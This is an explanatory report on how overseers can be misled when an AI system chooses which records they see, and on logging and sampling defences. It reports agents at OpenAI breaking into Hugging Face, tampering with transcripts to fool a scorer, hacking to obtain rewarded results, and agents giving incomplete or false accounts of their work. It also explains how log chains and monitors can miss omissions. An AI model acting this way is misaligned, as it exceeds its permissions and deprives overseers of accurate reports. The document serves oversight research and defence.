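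Debate seems to help most when the advisers have information that the judge lacks. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without that advantage it did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. This is encouraging for curation, where the viewer can't see the rest of the pool. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which the strongest alternative to debate was "double consultancy", where the judge hears separately from an adviser for each answer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing both sides' evidence, whether or not the advisers respond to each other.

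The gap in ability between judge and adviser also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games. Success rates fell in all four as the supervised system became stronger, though debate held up best.

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) tests debate with photographs. When two models that can interpret images disagree about what a picture shows, they argue before a less expert language model. They argue in words, so the study tests argument about images more than the choice of which true parts of an image to reveal.

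### What does not carry over to real footage

A digit has a few hundred pixels and a story a few thousand words. Both advisers could search all of it, and the quotation software could check quotes against a full copy. No full copy exists for an archive of protest footage, because the archive lacks whatever people filmed but never uploaded. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work with a much larger body of evidence.

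No single clip can settle how violent a march was overall, whereas one pixel can rule out the digit 6 and one quotation can settle what a character did. If a hostile curator shows five violent clips and an honest rival replies with five calm ones, half of what the viewer sees is violent, even if the true share is 5 percent.

The researchers knew the right answer and made sure an adviser defended it. Outside the laboratory, two curators may both mislead, or both want to hide the same clip. The advisers' training also made them poor at deceiving. Khan and colleagues found that models defending a wrong answer often conceded, and doubt that their results would apply to models that deceive more readily.

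**The opponent's access.** The honest player could always see everything the liar saw. Even so, honest advisers with the full story often missed the best quotation. A rival who has only the clips the curator released can't produce a clip the curator withheld. The *Forbes* reporter who asked Cruise about the dragging was in that position.

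## What can go wrong when an AI chooses the records its overseers inspect?

An *overseer*, the person who checks what an AI system has done, can reach a false conclusion from genuine records if the system chose which ones she sees. This matters most with an *untrusted system*, one whose good faith she cannot assume. AI agents often omit unfavourable facts when they report on their own work. In tests of 12 models, most file reviews skipped at least one file, and about 80 percent of those incomplete reviews did not disclose the omission. Two reports on a hacking incident in July 2026, however, did not find that an AI had deliberately picked genuine logs to mislead investigators.

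### More records than people can read

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* is an AI model that works through a task by running commands and using other software. OpenAI had given these agents hacking exercises, some of which were unintentionally impossible. It had meant to keep each agent isolated, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

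Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens (fragments of words). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each transcript were only a million tokens long, reading all 1,300 would take one person about 31 working years.

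The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These analysis agents searched the transcripts, labelled what they found and picked out passages for people to read. They also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators struggled to check.

OpenAI decided which transcripts the investigators received. It first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domains. To estimate how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR found the matching transcripts for only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15, then repeated the test on about 300 attack messages and matched a quarter of them to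 transcripts. It estimated the true share at roughly 30 percent because the search missed some matches.

A selection meant to cover the attack had therefore left out most of it, apparently without anyone trying to hide anything. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for the message board's address. When METR repeated its test on the larger collection, it could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose transcript it had.

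The larger collection also changed the findings, because it showed that some agents had tampered with their transcripts, so that the recorded command or its output was not the real one. METR counted at least 96 such transcripts, about 7 percent. It saw only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler tampering. OpenAI's technical report, also from August 2026, states that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI meant different logs or different runs.

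The incident mainly illustrates the problem of volume. It is not a known case of curated logs, since neither report describes the attacking agents choosing what investigators would read. When agents explained why they wanted to alter transcripts, they said they wanted to fool an automated scorer, not people. But the investigators relied on an AI model to select what they read, and the same model powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed.

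### Where a record can drop out

A record passes through six stages before an overseer reads it. A system that controls any one of these stages could leave something out, and every remaining entry would still be genuine and correctly signed.

| Stage | What could be missing | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Capture: a sensor or program makes the record | An event that no sensor covered | A witness, or someone with a separate recording |
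| Retention: storage keeps or deletes it | The minutes before the event | Someone who checks the stored records for gaps |
| Indexing: software adds labels and times | A serious event with a routine label | Someone who browses the raw records by time |
| Search: software finds matching records | Relevant records that the query doesn't match | Someone who tries another query or draws a random sample |
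| Summary: software describes the results | A fact that is in the records but not in the text | Someone who opens the records themselves |
| Display: a screen presents them | Items in a closed panel or far down a list | Someone who compares the screen with the full results |

Losses at the first two stages are often permanent. A tamper-evident log can expose a later deletion, but not an event that nobody recorded. At the last four stages the record still exists, so anyone with access to the storage could recover it, but only if they had a reason to look. A summary can quote the records accurately and still mislead, just as the advisers misled their judges with accurate quotes from a story the judges could not read.

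The Hugging Face investigation had smaller losses at several of these stages. Some agents communicated through services outside the main message board, so the copy that investigators received was incomplete. When the agents' computing environments reset, the transcripts lost some recent activity, which METR estimated at 3 to 4 percent. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so analysis agents helped reconstruct them. In tests against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI also removed some details before publication for commercial reasons and limited direct quotations of agents' reasoning to 30. METR said it lost nothing important to its conclusions this way, except where its report noted otherwise.

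A record can also get through all six stages without prompting anyone to act. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Responders traced the activity to agents using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, in which software reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made that assessment.

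### A collision in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse robot has a camera and a force sensor on each of its four sides, and signs everything they record. In an eight-hour shift, the cameras produce 32 hours of video. Each force sensor takes 1,000 readings a second, so the four produce about 115 million in the same shift.

A loaded trolley rolls into the front of the robot and injures a worker's hand. The robot's software selects ten seconds of front-camera video for the supervisor to review, along with the front force sensor's readings for the same ten seconds. The video shows the trolley rolling towards a stationary robot. The force readings peak once, below the safety limit. The supervisor checks the signatures, which are valid, and concludes that somebody forgot to set the trolley's brake.

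But the robot had knocked the trolley up a ramp with its left side shortly before the start of the clip, and the trolley then rolled back down. The left camera filmed the contact, and the left sensor recorded a peak above the limit.

The supervisor could have missed this earlier contact because of a choice at any stage:

- **Capture:** the left camera was set to record only while the robot was lifting something.
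- **Retention:** the software kept only the ten seconds around the injury.
- **Indexing:** it labelled the left sensor's peak "vibration".
- **Search:** it looked for records labelled "collision" and found only one.
- **Summary:** it wrote that the front sensor had stayed below its limit, which was true.
- **Display:** it put the left sensor's graph in a panel that she had to open.

The injured worker may have seen the robot hit the trolley, and a mechanic may find a dent on its left side. The supervisor could also find the problem herself if she knows the robot has four cameras and asks for the other three views. Unlike someone who receives clips of a march from a stranger, she can find out what records should exist.

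### Three reasons for the same omission

The software could have left out the left-hand records for quite different reasons.

**Deliberate concealment.** The software chose the front view because it would mislead the supervisor. For example, it may have learned that supervisors take robots out of service after serious collisions and chosen records that would keep this one running.

The software sent the overseers every collision it detected, but it relied on the same contact detector that the robot uses to steer, which doesn't recognise glancing blows. If the detector misses 10 of every 100 contacts, a selector that uses it will miss the same 10. A selector that also misses 10 percent, but independently, would miss only one of those 10 on average.

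Asking the software what it can't detect won't solve this. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that even an honest system's report can't reveal the system's own blind spots. A dishonest system could also hide its ability to tell two things apart. No test of its behaviour can prove that it has this ability, because it can act exactly like a system that doesn't. A suitable test can, however, expose a system that falsely claims the ability.

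A selector trained on reviewers' approval could learn to produce what looks good to them instead of what they need. Supervisors had given high ratings to short clips with one obvious cause. The left camera's footage was dark and confusing, so software trained on those ratings learned to leave such footage out. OpenAI describes a similar problem in the training of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, though it didn't involve selecting records. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result.

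Someone with access to all the records could begin to tell these explanations apart by comparing many omissions. Concealment should mostly remove records that make the robot look bad, including contacts its detector registered. A blind spot should remove glancing blows regardless of who was at fault, and tuning should remove dark or complicated footage. The supervisor can't make this comparison from the one selection she received.

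The distinction can be hard to draw in practice. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to the company's private software and described it as temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent that summarised this for METR did not make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

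METR saw no clear lie in either answer, and noted that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. That suggests a shared blind spot more than concealment, but does not rule out concealment. Simple mistakes also affected the analysis. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

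### Selection for doctors and police supervisors

Doctors and police supervisors also have more recordings than they can comfortably review, but the software that helps them isn't choosing which records of its own conduct to show them. In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a camera the size of a large pill that takes tens of thousands of pictures as it passes through the gut. Software can pick out the frames that look abnormal so the doctor doesn't have to examine every frame.

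We can't judge whether the time saved is worthwhile without knowing how many findings the doctor now misses. Suppose 100 patients each have one lesion. If the software selects a frame showing the lesion in 95 of them, and the doctor recognises 90 percent of the lesions she sees, she finds about 86. If she would have found only 80 by looking through every picture, because she gets tired, the selection helps patients overall. But for the five patients whose lesions the software leaves out, she sees only genuine pictures of healthy tissue, with nothing to suggest that a lesion is missing.

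As with the home-camera summaries, somebody can count those five only by examining what the software left out. If researchers count only the lesions the doctor finds in the selected frames, the software will appear to miss nothing. The same applies to any AI that selects logs for an overseer.

Police body-camera footage is harder to score because no test can confirm misconduct the way another examination can sometimes confirm a lesion. Software might transcribe what officers say and alert a supervisor to insults or threats. It could save her many hours but never show her an officer who shoves someone without speaking. Even reviewers who watched the unflagged footage might disagree about whether a shove was justified.

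Error rates from either field would be a useful baseline for ordinary mistakes, but they don't apply to an untrusted system. An AI agent that selects records of its own work may benefit if its overseer sees less. The medical software gains nothing when a doctor overlooks a lesion, and the lesion doesn't change its appearance to avoid detection.

### What agents leave out about their own work

The best direct evidence comes from agents' reports on tasks they have just finished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 AI agents to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service, each small enough for the agent to take in at once. They gave the agents no reason to lie and asked them to report how they had decided what to cover.

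They then compared each report with a full log of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as seen if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68 percent. The table shows what the agents reported about this.

| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
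| It had not covered every file | 152 | 19.6% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| It had covered every file | 409 | 52.8% |

The middle row is closest to misleading curation because the agent did not falsely claim a complete review. A checker who looked only for false claims would miss about a third of the misleading reports.

The models differed in how they misled. Grok-4.6 left 82 reviews incomplete, said nothing about the gap in 54 of them and falsely claimed full coverage in 8. Claude Opus 5 never kept silent about a gap, but made a false claim in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews. Checking each statement for accuracy would therefore work much better against Opus 5 than against Grok.

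The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. Requiring the agents to share the work with helper agents increased coverage, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete remained misleading. Smyth and colleagues also note that Anthropic acknowledges that its model Opus 5 can pass on helpers' claims without verifying them. The agent that reports to the overseer may therefore not know that its report leaves something out.

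This test has limits. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each report disclosed the gap, although the log established which files the agent had opened. Smyth and colleagues used only five file-review tasks and deliberately did not judge intent. The agents also wrote reports about their own work, whereas a selector would choose logs for someone else to read. An agent that doesn't mention unopened files might also fail to select the log entries that reveal them, but the study did not test that.

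*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes similar behaviour in agents that could not open a file or web page. They made up a result and answered confidently without mentioning the failure. Nobody had told them to deceive, and agents often meet such failures in ordinary use.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts problems that users reported. In 679 of them, or 10.3 percent, an agent misrepresented what it had done. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. Such complaints can't show how often agents do this, and they probably undercount silent omissions, because users can report only what they discover.

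Incentives can make the problem worse. *DecepEval* (2026) found that agents deceived more often when they had an inducement to do so than under neutral conditions, in all three kinds of task. In one case, an agent requested approval for a release and cited an authorisation without disclosing that it was no longer valid. A valid signature on the authorisation would not have revealed this.

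## Can cryptography prove that nothing was left out?

If someone locks in the full list of what a device logged before anyone chooses from it, cryptography can prove that a selection includes everything logged in a given period, but not that the device logged everything that happened. Standards for live and surveillance video can now expose a piece missing from the middle of a recording, but footage that starts late or stops early can still pass. Researchers have applied similar methods to AI agents' logs, with the same limit.

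Suppose an investigator asks a server for everything a street camera recorded between 14:00 and 14:10, and receives three clips. Valid signatures establish that the clips are genuine, but they don't rule out a fourth. For that, she needs evidence about the whole set, and that evidence has to date from before anyone had a reason to hide part of it.

### A recording with a piece missing

A camera could divide a one-minute recording into six ten-second segments. For each segment, it would add a number and the fingerprint (hash) of the previous segment, then sign the result. Records linked this way form a *hash chain*. The fingerprints below are shortened to two characters.

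| Segment | Its own fingerprint | Previous fingerprint stored in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | None |
| 2 | B2 | A1 |
| 3 | C3 | B2 |
| 4 | D4 | C3 |
| 5 | E5 | D4 |
| 6 | F6 | E5 |

A curator deletes segment 4 and sends the other five. All five signatures are valid, because he hasn't changed those segments. But software that checks the sequence finds two faults after segment 3. The next segment is numbered 5 instead of 4, and its stored fingerprint is D4 instead of C3. The curator can't correct either value without the camera's secret key.

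The viewer can see from the numbers that ten seconds are missing. If anyone later produces a segment 4, she can use the stored fingerprint to check that it is the one the camera recorded.

### Live video

Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard has two methods of this kind for live streams. The Streaming Video Technology Alliance, an industry group, publishes software that checks both.

The Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *Manifest Box Validation* covers a method in which every segment carries a full signed manifest that names the previous segment's manifest. If segment 4 is missing, the manifest named in segment 5 doesn't match segment 3's, and the software reports a broken chain.

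The Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *VSI/EMSG Validation* describes a lighter method. The start of the stream carries one manifest and a set of short-lived session keys. Each segment then needs only a small signed message with its hash and sequence number. The software distinguishes gaps, duplicates and out-of-order segments, and lists the missing sequence numbers for each gap.

Both methods reveal segments that are missing or out of order within a stream, which an ordinary manifest on a finished file may not do. They are weaker at the start and end of the stream. With the manifest method, the software skips the comparison for the first segment it receives, so a viewer who gets only segments 3 to 6 sees no chain error, even though segment 3 refers to a predecessor she doesn't have. Neither method's instructions describe a check that the stream has reached its end. This is reasonable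 for live television, which people join late and leave early, but a curator can still start a clip at the punch and leave out the shove before it.

Where the signing happens also matters. In a demonstration that Kirk Haller describes, a separate program watches a folder for new segments and signs them there. If a producer cut to another camera before the video reached that folder, the sequence numbers would continue without a gap. Each chain also covers only one stream, so it could not link the 200 clips that different people filmed at the march.

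### Surveillance cameras

The camera manufacturer Axis offers signed video that an operator can switch on for a channel or a single stream, according to its *Signed Video*. ONVIF, which writes standards for network cameras, is preparing a common method so that one tool can check footage from many manufacturers. It expects to publish the final version at the end of 2026.

Under ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026), the camera hashes the frames in each short group of pictures and signs a list of the hashes. The signed record also contains start and end times, a running counter and the hash of the first frame in the previous group. ONVIF recommends splitting any group that lasts more than five seconds, so that a long stretch of video doesn't go unsigned.

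Checking software can give four results: authentic, authentic with missing pieces, not authentic, and not signed. The second is unusual and useful because the viewer learns that the frames she has are genuine but that others are missing. She still can't tell whether someone deleted the missing frames or a poor network connection lost them. Cameras may leave out the list of hashes to save bandwidth, and the software then can't identify which frames are missing. Anyone can also strip all the signatures, leaving ordinary unsigned video.

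ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*, a guide for buyers and manufacturers, states that a user can export a selected time interval and still verify it. Police need this because copying a month of footage to prove what happened in ten minutes would be impractical. But a misleadingly short export also passes verification. The signed times show when the excerpt begins and ends, so a viewer at least knows which period it covers and can ask about the rest.

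### Cutting off the end

Deleting the end of a record is harder to detect than deleting the middle. If the curator sends segments 1 to 5 and withholds segment 6, the numbers are still consecutive and every fingerprint still matches. Each segment's fingerprint is stored only in the next segment, so nothing in the first five shows that a sixth existed.

This is a serious weakness in computer security, because an intruder wants to delete the latest entries, the ones that recorded the break-in. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, proposed replacing separate proofs for each entry with a single tag that covers the whole log. In simplified form:

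1. Before the log starts, the machine creates a secret key and gives a copy to a trusted server. It then writes an opening entry.
2. For each new entry, the machine uses the current key to compute a code, and hashes that code together with the existing tag to make a new tag.
3. It turns the key into a new one with a function that nobody can reverse, then erases the old key and the separate code.
4. When the log ends, it writes a closing entry, updates the tag one last time and erases the remaining key.

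An intruder who breaks in after entry 100 and wants to remove entries 98 to 100 would need the tag as it stood after entry 97. The machine has overwritten that tag, and he can't recompute it because the old keys are gone. If he deletes the entries anyway, an auditor with the original key can work through the log and find that the tag doesn't match.

The opening and closing steps cover two other cases. If the intruder deletes the entire log, the trusted server still has a record that it existed. If he stops the machine from logging, the closing entry will be missing.

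Ma and Tsudik also designed a version that anyone can check with a public key. On a 1.73 GHz laptop, the fastest variant took under 6 milliseconds to add an entry and about 21 seconds to check 10,000 entries. *Provable Security of the Ma-Tsudik Forward-Secure Sequential Aggregate MAC Scheme* (Hirose and Shikata, 2019) says the security of the secret-key version was still an open question, and proves that a slightly different scheme is secure under standard assumptions.

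The design protects only entries from before the break-in. It assumes that the machine worked as intended until then and erased its old keys. An untrusted AI system that ran its own log from the start could keep every key and rewrite any entry.

### Checking one entry without reading the whole log

A single tag requires the auditor to process every entry, even if she cares about only one. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. For a log with eight entries, the log keeper computes a fingerprint of each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new fingerprints. Repeating the pairing and hashing gives two, then one, called the *root*. Changing any entry changes the root.

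To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the keeper supplies only three fingerprints: that of entry 4, the combined one for entries 1 and 2, and the combined one for entries 5 to 8. The viewer hashes entry 3, combines the result with these fingerprints to compute the root, and checks that it matches the log's root. Doubling the size of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof. C2PA already uses such proofs within some video files, so that a player can check one chunk without the rest.

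Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, applied the idea to logs whose keeper might be dishonest. In their system, the keeper must be able to prove that an entry is still in the log and that the current log agrees with the version auditors saw earlier. Once an auditor has seen a root that covers an entry, the second proof stops the keeper from quietly dropping it, even if it is one of the newest. According to Crosby and Wallach's slides, the system handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second. But the proofs protect a log only if auditors keep asking for them.

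### Proving that an answer is complete

None of this yet helps the investigator who asked for ten minutes of footage, because the server could prove that the three clips it returned are in the log and still withhold a fourth. Premkumar Devanbu and co-authors developed a way to prove that the answer to a database query is complete. Their method relies on keeping the entries in order.

Suppose the owner of the street camera sorts 512 clips by start time, builds a Merkle tree over them and signs the root. A separate server, which the investigator doesn't trust, answers her request for clips that started between 14:00 and 14:10. It has to return five entries:

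| Position in the log | Start time | Why the server must return it |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 13:58 | The last entry before the period |
| 58 | 14:01 | Within the period |
| 59 | 14:04 | Within the period |
| 60 | 14:07 | Within the period |
| 61 | 14:12 | The first entry after the period |

Each entry comes with nine fingerprints that link it to the signed root. They also fix its position, because the calculation depends on whether each fingerprint goes on the left or the right. The investigator checks that the five positions are consecutive and that the two outer entries fall outside her ten minutes. If the server leaves out clip 59, it can't hide the jump from 58 to 60. If there were no clips in the period, two consecutive entries, one before it and one after, would prove that. In another paper, Crosby and Wallach (2009) study the related question of how an untrusted server can prove that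 an item is or isn't in a set.

The proof depends on the owner sorting the log correctly. If the owner filed a clip from 14:05 among the evening's entries, the server's answer to a query covering 14:05 would omit the clip and still pass the check. Someone therefore has to check the order of the whole log at least once.

The investigator's choice of search also matters. A start time is easy to define, but "violent" is a judgement that somebody has to record as a label. A server can prove that it returned every clip labelled "violent", but that doesn't help if the labels are wrong. In the warehouse example, a complete answer to a search for "collision" would still have left out the peak labelled "vibration". The supervisor would do better to ask for every record from all four sides over a generous period.

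### When two people see different logs

A dishonest keeper could also maintain two logs. Suppose a police force gives a defence lawyer the root of a log without clip 59, and gives a journalist the root of a log that includes it. Each log is internally consistent, so every proof either person requests will pass. Security researchers call this a *split view*.

The lawyer and the journalist can catch it only by comparing roots. If their logs have the same number of entries, the roots should be identical. If one log is longer, the keeper should be able to prove that it extends the shorter one, and here the keeper can't.

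Website security relies on a public system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that identify websites. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same structure to the actions of AI agents, says these proofs guarantee that a log "has not forked". They guarantee this only for versions of the log that somebody has compared. A public log has many readers who can compare versions, but a company's internal log may have only one reader.

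A sole reader can insist that the keeper regularly publish the root somewhere the keeper can't change it. Publishing it more often leaves the keeper less time to rewrite recent entries unnoticed.

### Signed collections

C2PA has a simpler tool for sets of files, the *collection data hash*. One manifest lists the hash of every file in a collection, such as a folder of photographs. If the curator of the march clips signed his five files this way, anyone checking the manifest could detect whether one had been swapped for another.

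That would prove which five clips he chose, but not what he left out. C2PA does not require a collection to include every file in a folder, and warns that someone could therefore add files without invalidating the signature. A viewer who finds a valid signature on "the march collection" might easily take it as proof that the collection is complete.

The same tool would be more useful to the archive. If the archive signed a list of all 200 clips before anyone made a selection, a viewer who received five could see that there were 195 others. She could also check whether any other clip she came across was on the list. The curator might then have to explain why he chose those five. The list still wouldn't show which clips the archive had rejected.

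### What no proof covers

All of these methods cover only what someone has logged. A camera pointed at the burning bin can produce footage with a perfect provenance chain that shows nothing of the surroundings. If the warehouse robot's left camera was off at the moment of contact, a server could prove that it had returned everything from that camera for that moment, even though there was no footage to return.

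If someone switches a device off before it makes its first signature, the chain has not begun, so there is no gap to find. The trusted server in Ma and Tsudik's design helps only once the log has started. Before then, evidence of an omission has to come from outside the log, such as a rota showing that an officer was on patrol with a camera from 14:00. Axis' setting raises a similar problem, because a viewer who receives unsigned video can't tell from the file whether signing was off or someone stripped the signatures.

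Writing log entries at a fixed rate can make omissions show up as gaps. Ma and Tsudik considered this method but thought it wasteful, because most computer events are irregular. Their objection is weaker for a surveillance camera that records continuously, since it already produces frames at a steady rate. If such a camera signs the time every few seconds, an hour without signatures needs an explanation.

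The last problem is that a complete record may be too long to watch. The warehouse supervisor could receive all 32 hours of video from the shift, with proof that nothing is missing, and still not find the contact with the trolley. The volume may even help a sender who wants the contact to go unnoticed. A viewer can search or sample a complete record fairly, but she still needs the time to do so.

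### Logs of what AI agents do

Several papers from 2026 apply hash chains and Merkle trees to AI agents' logs. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) is the most useful for overseers because it proves what these logs can't establish. An agent that obeyed its rules and one that broke a rule but left the act out of its log can submit identical logs with identical valid signatures, so an overseer can't distinguish them by checking the logs. One authenticated entry can help prove that an agent broke a rule, but confirming that it never did requires independent records that would have shown any violation.

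*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also cites an experiment on *harnesses*, the software that runs an agent. Researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The test was small and used planted faults, so it doesn't show how an outside log would perform against an agent trying to avoid it. But the hash chain's failure is what the proof predicts, because a chain preserves whatever enters it, true or false. The same would apply to the transcripts that agents tampered with before the Hugging Face break-in.

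*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a working system, lists completeness as "an explicit non-goal" because the recorder protects only the events that reach it. *Mandato* (2026) appears to promise more, claiming that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. Its system checks an agent's actions against signed permissions and records each resulting decision. The two papers are compatible if completeness in *Mandato* means that no recorded decision is missing from the log.

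Combining permission with logging is a good way to narrow the gap. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a separate machine decides whether an agent may use a tool and logs each decision, and the agent has no access to the keys. If the agent can act only through this machine, every action leaves a record. The log doesn't cover actions taken by any other route, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised.

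The company that runs the agent may also want to hide something. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log the company controls can reveal tampering, but auditors must still rely on the company. *aiAuthZ* accepts that someone with enough access could rewrite its entire log, and that only a fingerprint stored elsewhere would expose this. An overseer who doesn't trust the agent should therefore keep the agent's log on another system, and one who doesn't trust the company needs at least a copy of the log's root stored outside the company.

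### Privacy

The strongest objection to complete disclosure is that it exposes people who have done nothing wrong. Publishing all 200 clips of the march would show the faces of people who never agreed to appear in a public archive, and some of them could lose their jobs or be arrested. One of C2PA's design goals is to give users control over their own information, which conflicts with a rule against leaving anything out.

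One reply is to publish the list without the footage. Fingerprints and times for 200 clips show how many exist without showing anyone's face. *Mandato* similarly stores hashes in place of sensitive values, which it describes as a way to limit the personal data it keeps under European law. A plain hash of something short, such as a car's number plate, is easy to reverse by trying every possible plate, but adding a long random value before hashing prevents that.

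Another option is to encrypt the contents and open only the relevant entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts by default and lets its operator disclose individual events. The investigator's ten-minute query could work the same way, because she needs the times of the clips just before and after the period but not their footage.

*aiAuthZ* erases the contents of old entries but keeps their fingerprints, so the chain still verifies, and it logs the erasure. A company can therefore honour a request to delete personal data without breaking its records. It could also set a short retention period and lawfully destroy embarrassing footage, leaving proof that a clip existed but no way to see it.

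These methods protect privacy but lose some of the benefit of completeness. A viewer with five open clips and 195 sealed ones knows how little of the archive she has seen, which is much better than not knowing. But she doesn't know whether the sealed clips show people fighting or singing, and if the curator decides which ones to unseal, he is again selecting the evidence she sees.

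## Do random sampling and rival curators solve the problem?

Random sampling and rival curators each solve part of the problem. A viewer who draws clips at random from a fixed archive can soon tell whether the clips a curator showed her are typical, but she will probably miss a single decisive clip. A rival curator will look for that clip if he has access to it and wants her to see it. If the clip isn't in the archive, she needs footage from somebody else's camera.

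### Drawing the clips at random

Suppose the viewer who received five violent clips of the march gets access to the archive and draws 20 of the 200 clips at random. Watching them takes her 40 minutes. As before, 60 of the 200 show violence if the march was violent, and 10 do if it was mostly peaceful. If she calls the march violent whenever three or more of her 20 clips show violence, she will misjudge about 3 percent of violent marches and 7 percent of peaceful ones. She doesn't need to know who the curator is, what he wants or how he chose his five.

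The order of the steps matters:

1. The archive fixes a numbered list of its clips and publishes a fingerprint of the list, as the previous section described.
2. The viewer states how many clips she will draw and what will count as violent.
3. Only then does anyone generate the random numbers, from a source that the curator can't predict or influence, such as the next public lottery draw.
4. A rule that she published in advance turns those numbers into positions on the list.
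5. The archive hands over the clips at those positions. If it can't produce one, she counts that clip as violent.

If the list were still open at step 3, the curator could delete an awkward clip once he knew she had drawn it. If he could predict the numbers, he could put the awkward clips in positions she would not draw. Letting him make the draw in private is just as bad, because he can repeat it until he likes the result. Even if the sample is large enough to catch an awkward clip 95 percent of the time, one draw in 20 will miss, so he could use a computer to find a clean draw in about 20 attempts.

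A viewer who only wants to satisfy herself can choose a random sample by rolling dice. A public lottery draw is useful for convincing other people, who would otherwise have to trust that she hadn't repeated the draw until she got a sample she liked.

A curator can still pad the archive before the list of files is finalized. If he adds 1,800 calm clips to an archive of 200, ten of them violent, the violent share falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The viewer can limit this by sampling random times and cameras instead of files, because splitting one calm recording into ten files then wouldn't change the odds.

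### Why sampling misses rare events

Call a clip *telling* if it would change the viewer's mind. If a fraction *f* of the pool is telling and she draws *k* clips, her chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Each draw misses with probability 1 − *f*, and she fails only if all *k* draws miss.

| Share of the pool that is telling | Chance that 50 draws find at least one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
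|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes a large pool. In an archive of only 200 clips, 50 random draws have a 69 percent chance of including at least one of four telling clips, rather than the 64 percent the formula gives. But if only one clip shows the bottle thrown before the police pushed into the marchers, she would have to watch 190 of the 200 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

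The warehouse supervisor is worse off, because the robot's contact with the trolley might fill only one of the 11,520 ten-second segments in her 32 hours of video. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it by random sampling, she would have to watch more than 30 hours.

Random sampling works well for estimating how violent a march was, but poorly for finding out who started a fight. A clean sample is also less reassuring than it seems. If an overseer checks 299 random entries from an AI agent's log of a million and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the entries are bad, but that could still mean almost 10,000 bad entries.

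Small samples can expose large gaps, though. METR's random check of OpenAI's first set of Hugging Face transcripts matched only three of 15 attack messages. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of matches is 4 to 48 percent, so even this rough estimate showed that more than half of the messages were missing.

### Checking one claim at random

A random check can also help a viewer who has time to check only one thing, provided the other side has to commit to a story first. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, give the example of a worker who tells an employer that he did well in two previous jobs. The employer has time to interview only one of his former bosses. She hears his account of both jobs, tosses a coin to decide whom to call, and hires him if that boss confirms what he said.

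An honest worker always passes. One who lied about a single job passes half the time, and one who lied about both never does.

Let *d* be the probability that the worker deserves the job. If she rejects everyone, she is wrong with probability *d*. If she uses the coin, she is wrong with probability at most (1 − *d*)/2. If she chooses the better rule for the *d* she faces, she is wrong at most a third of the time.

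Random checking isn't always the best rule. Suppose each job earns a score between 0 and 1, all scores are equally likely, and the employer wants workers whose two scores add up to at least 1. The coin toss then gives the wrong answer 25 percent of the time, which is no better than ignoring the worker's account and checking one job. If she instead lets him choose the evidence and hires anyone who can prove a score of at least two-thirds in either job, her error rate falls to about 17 percent.

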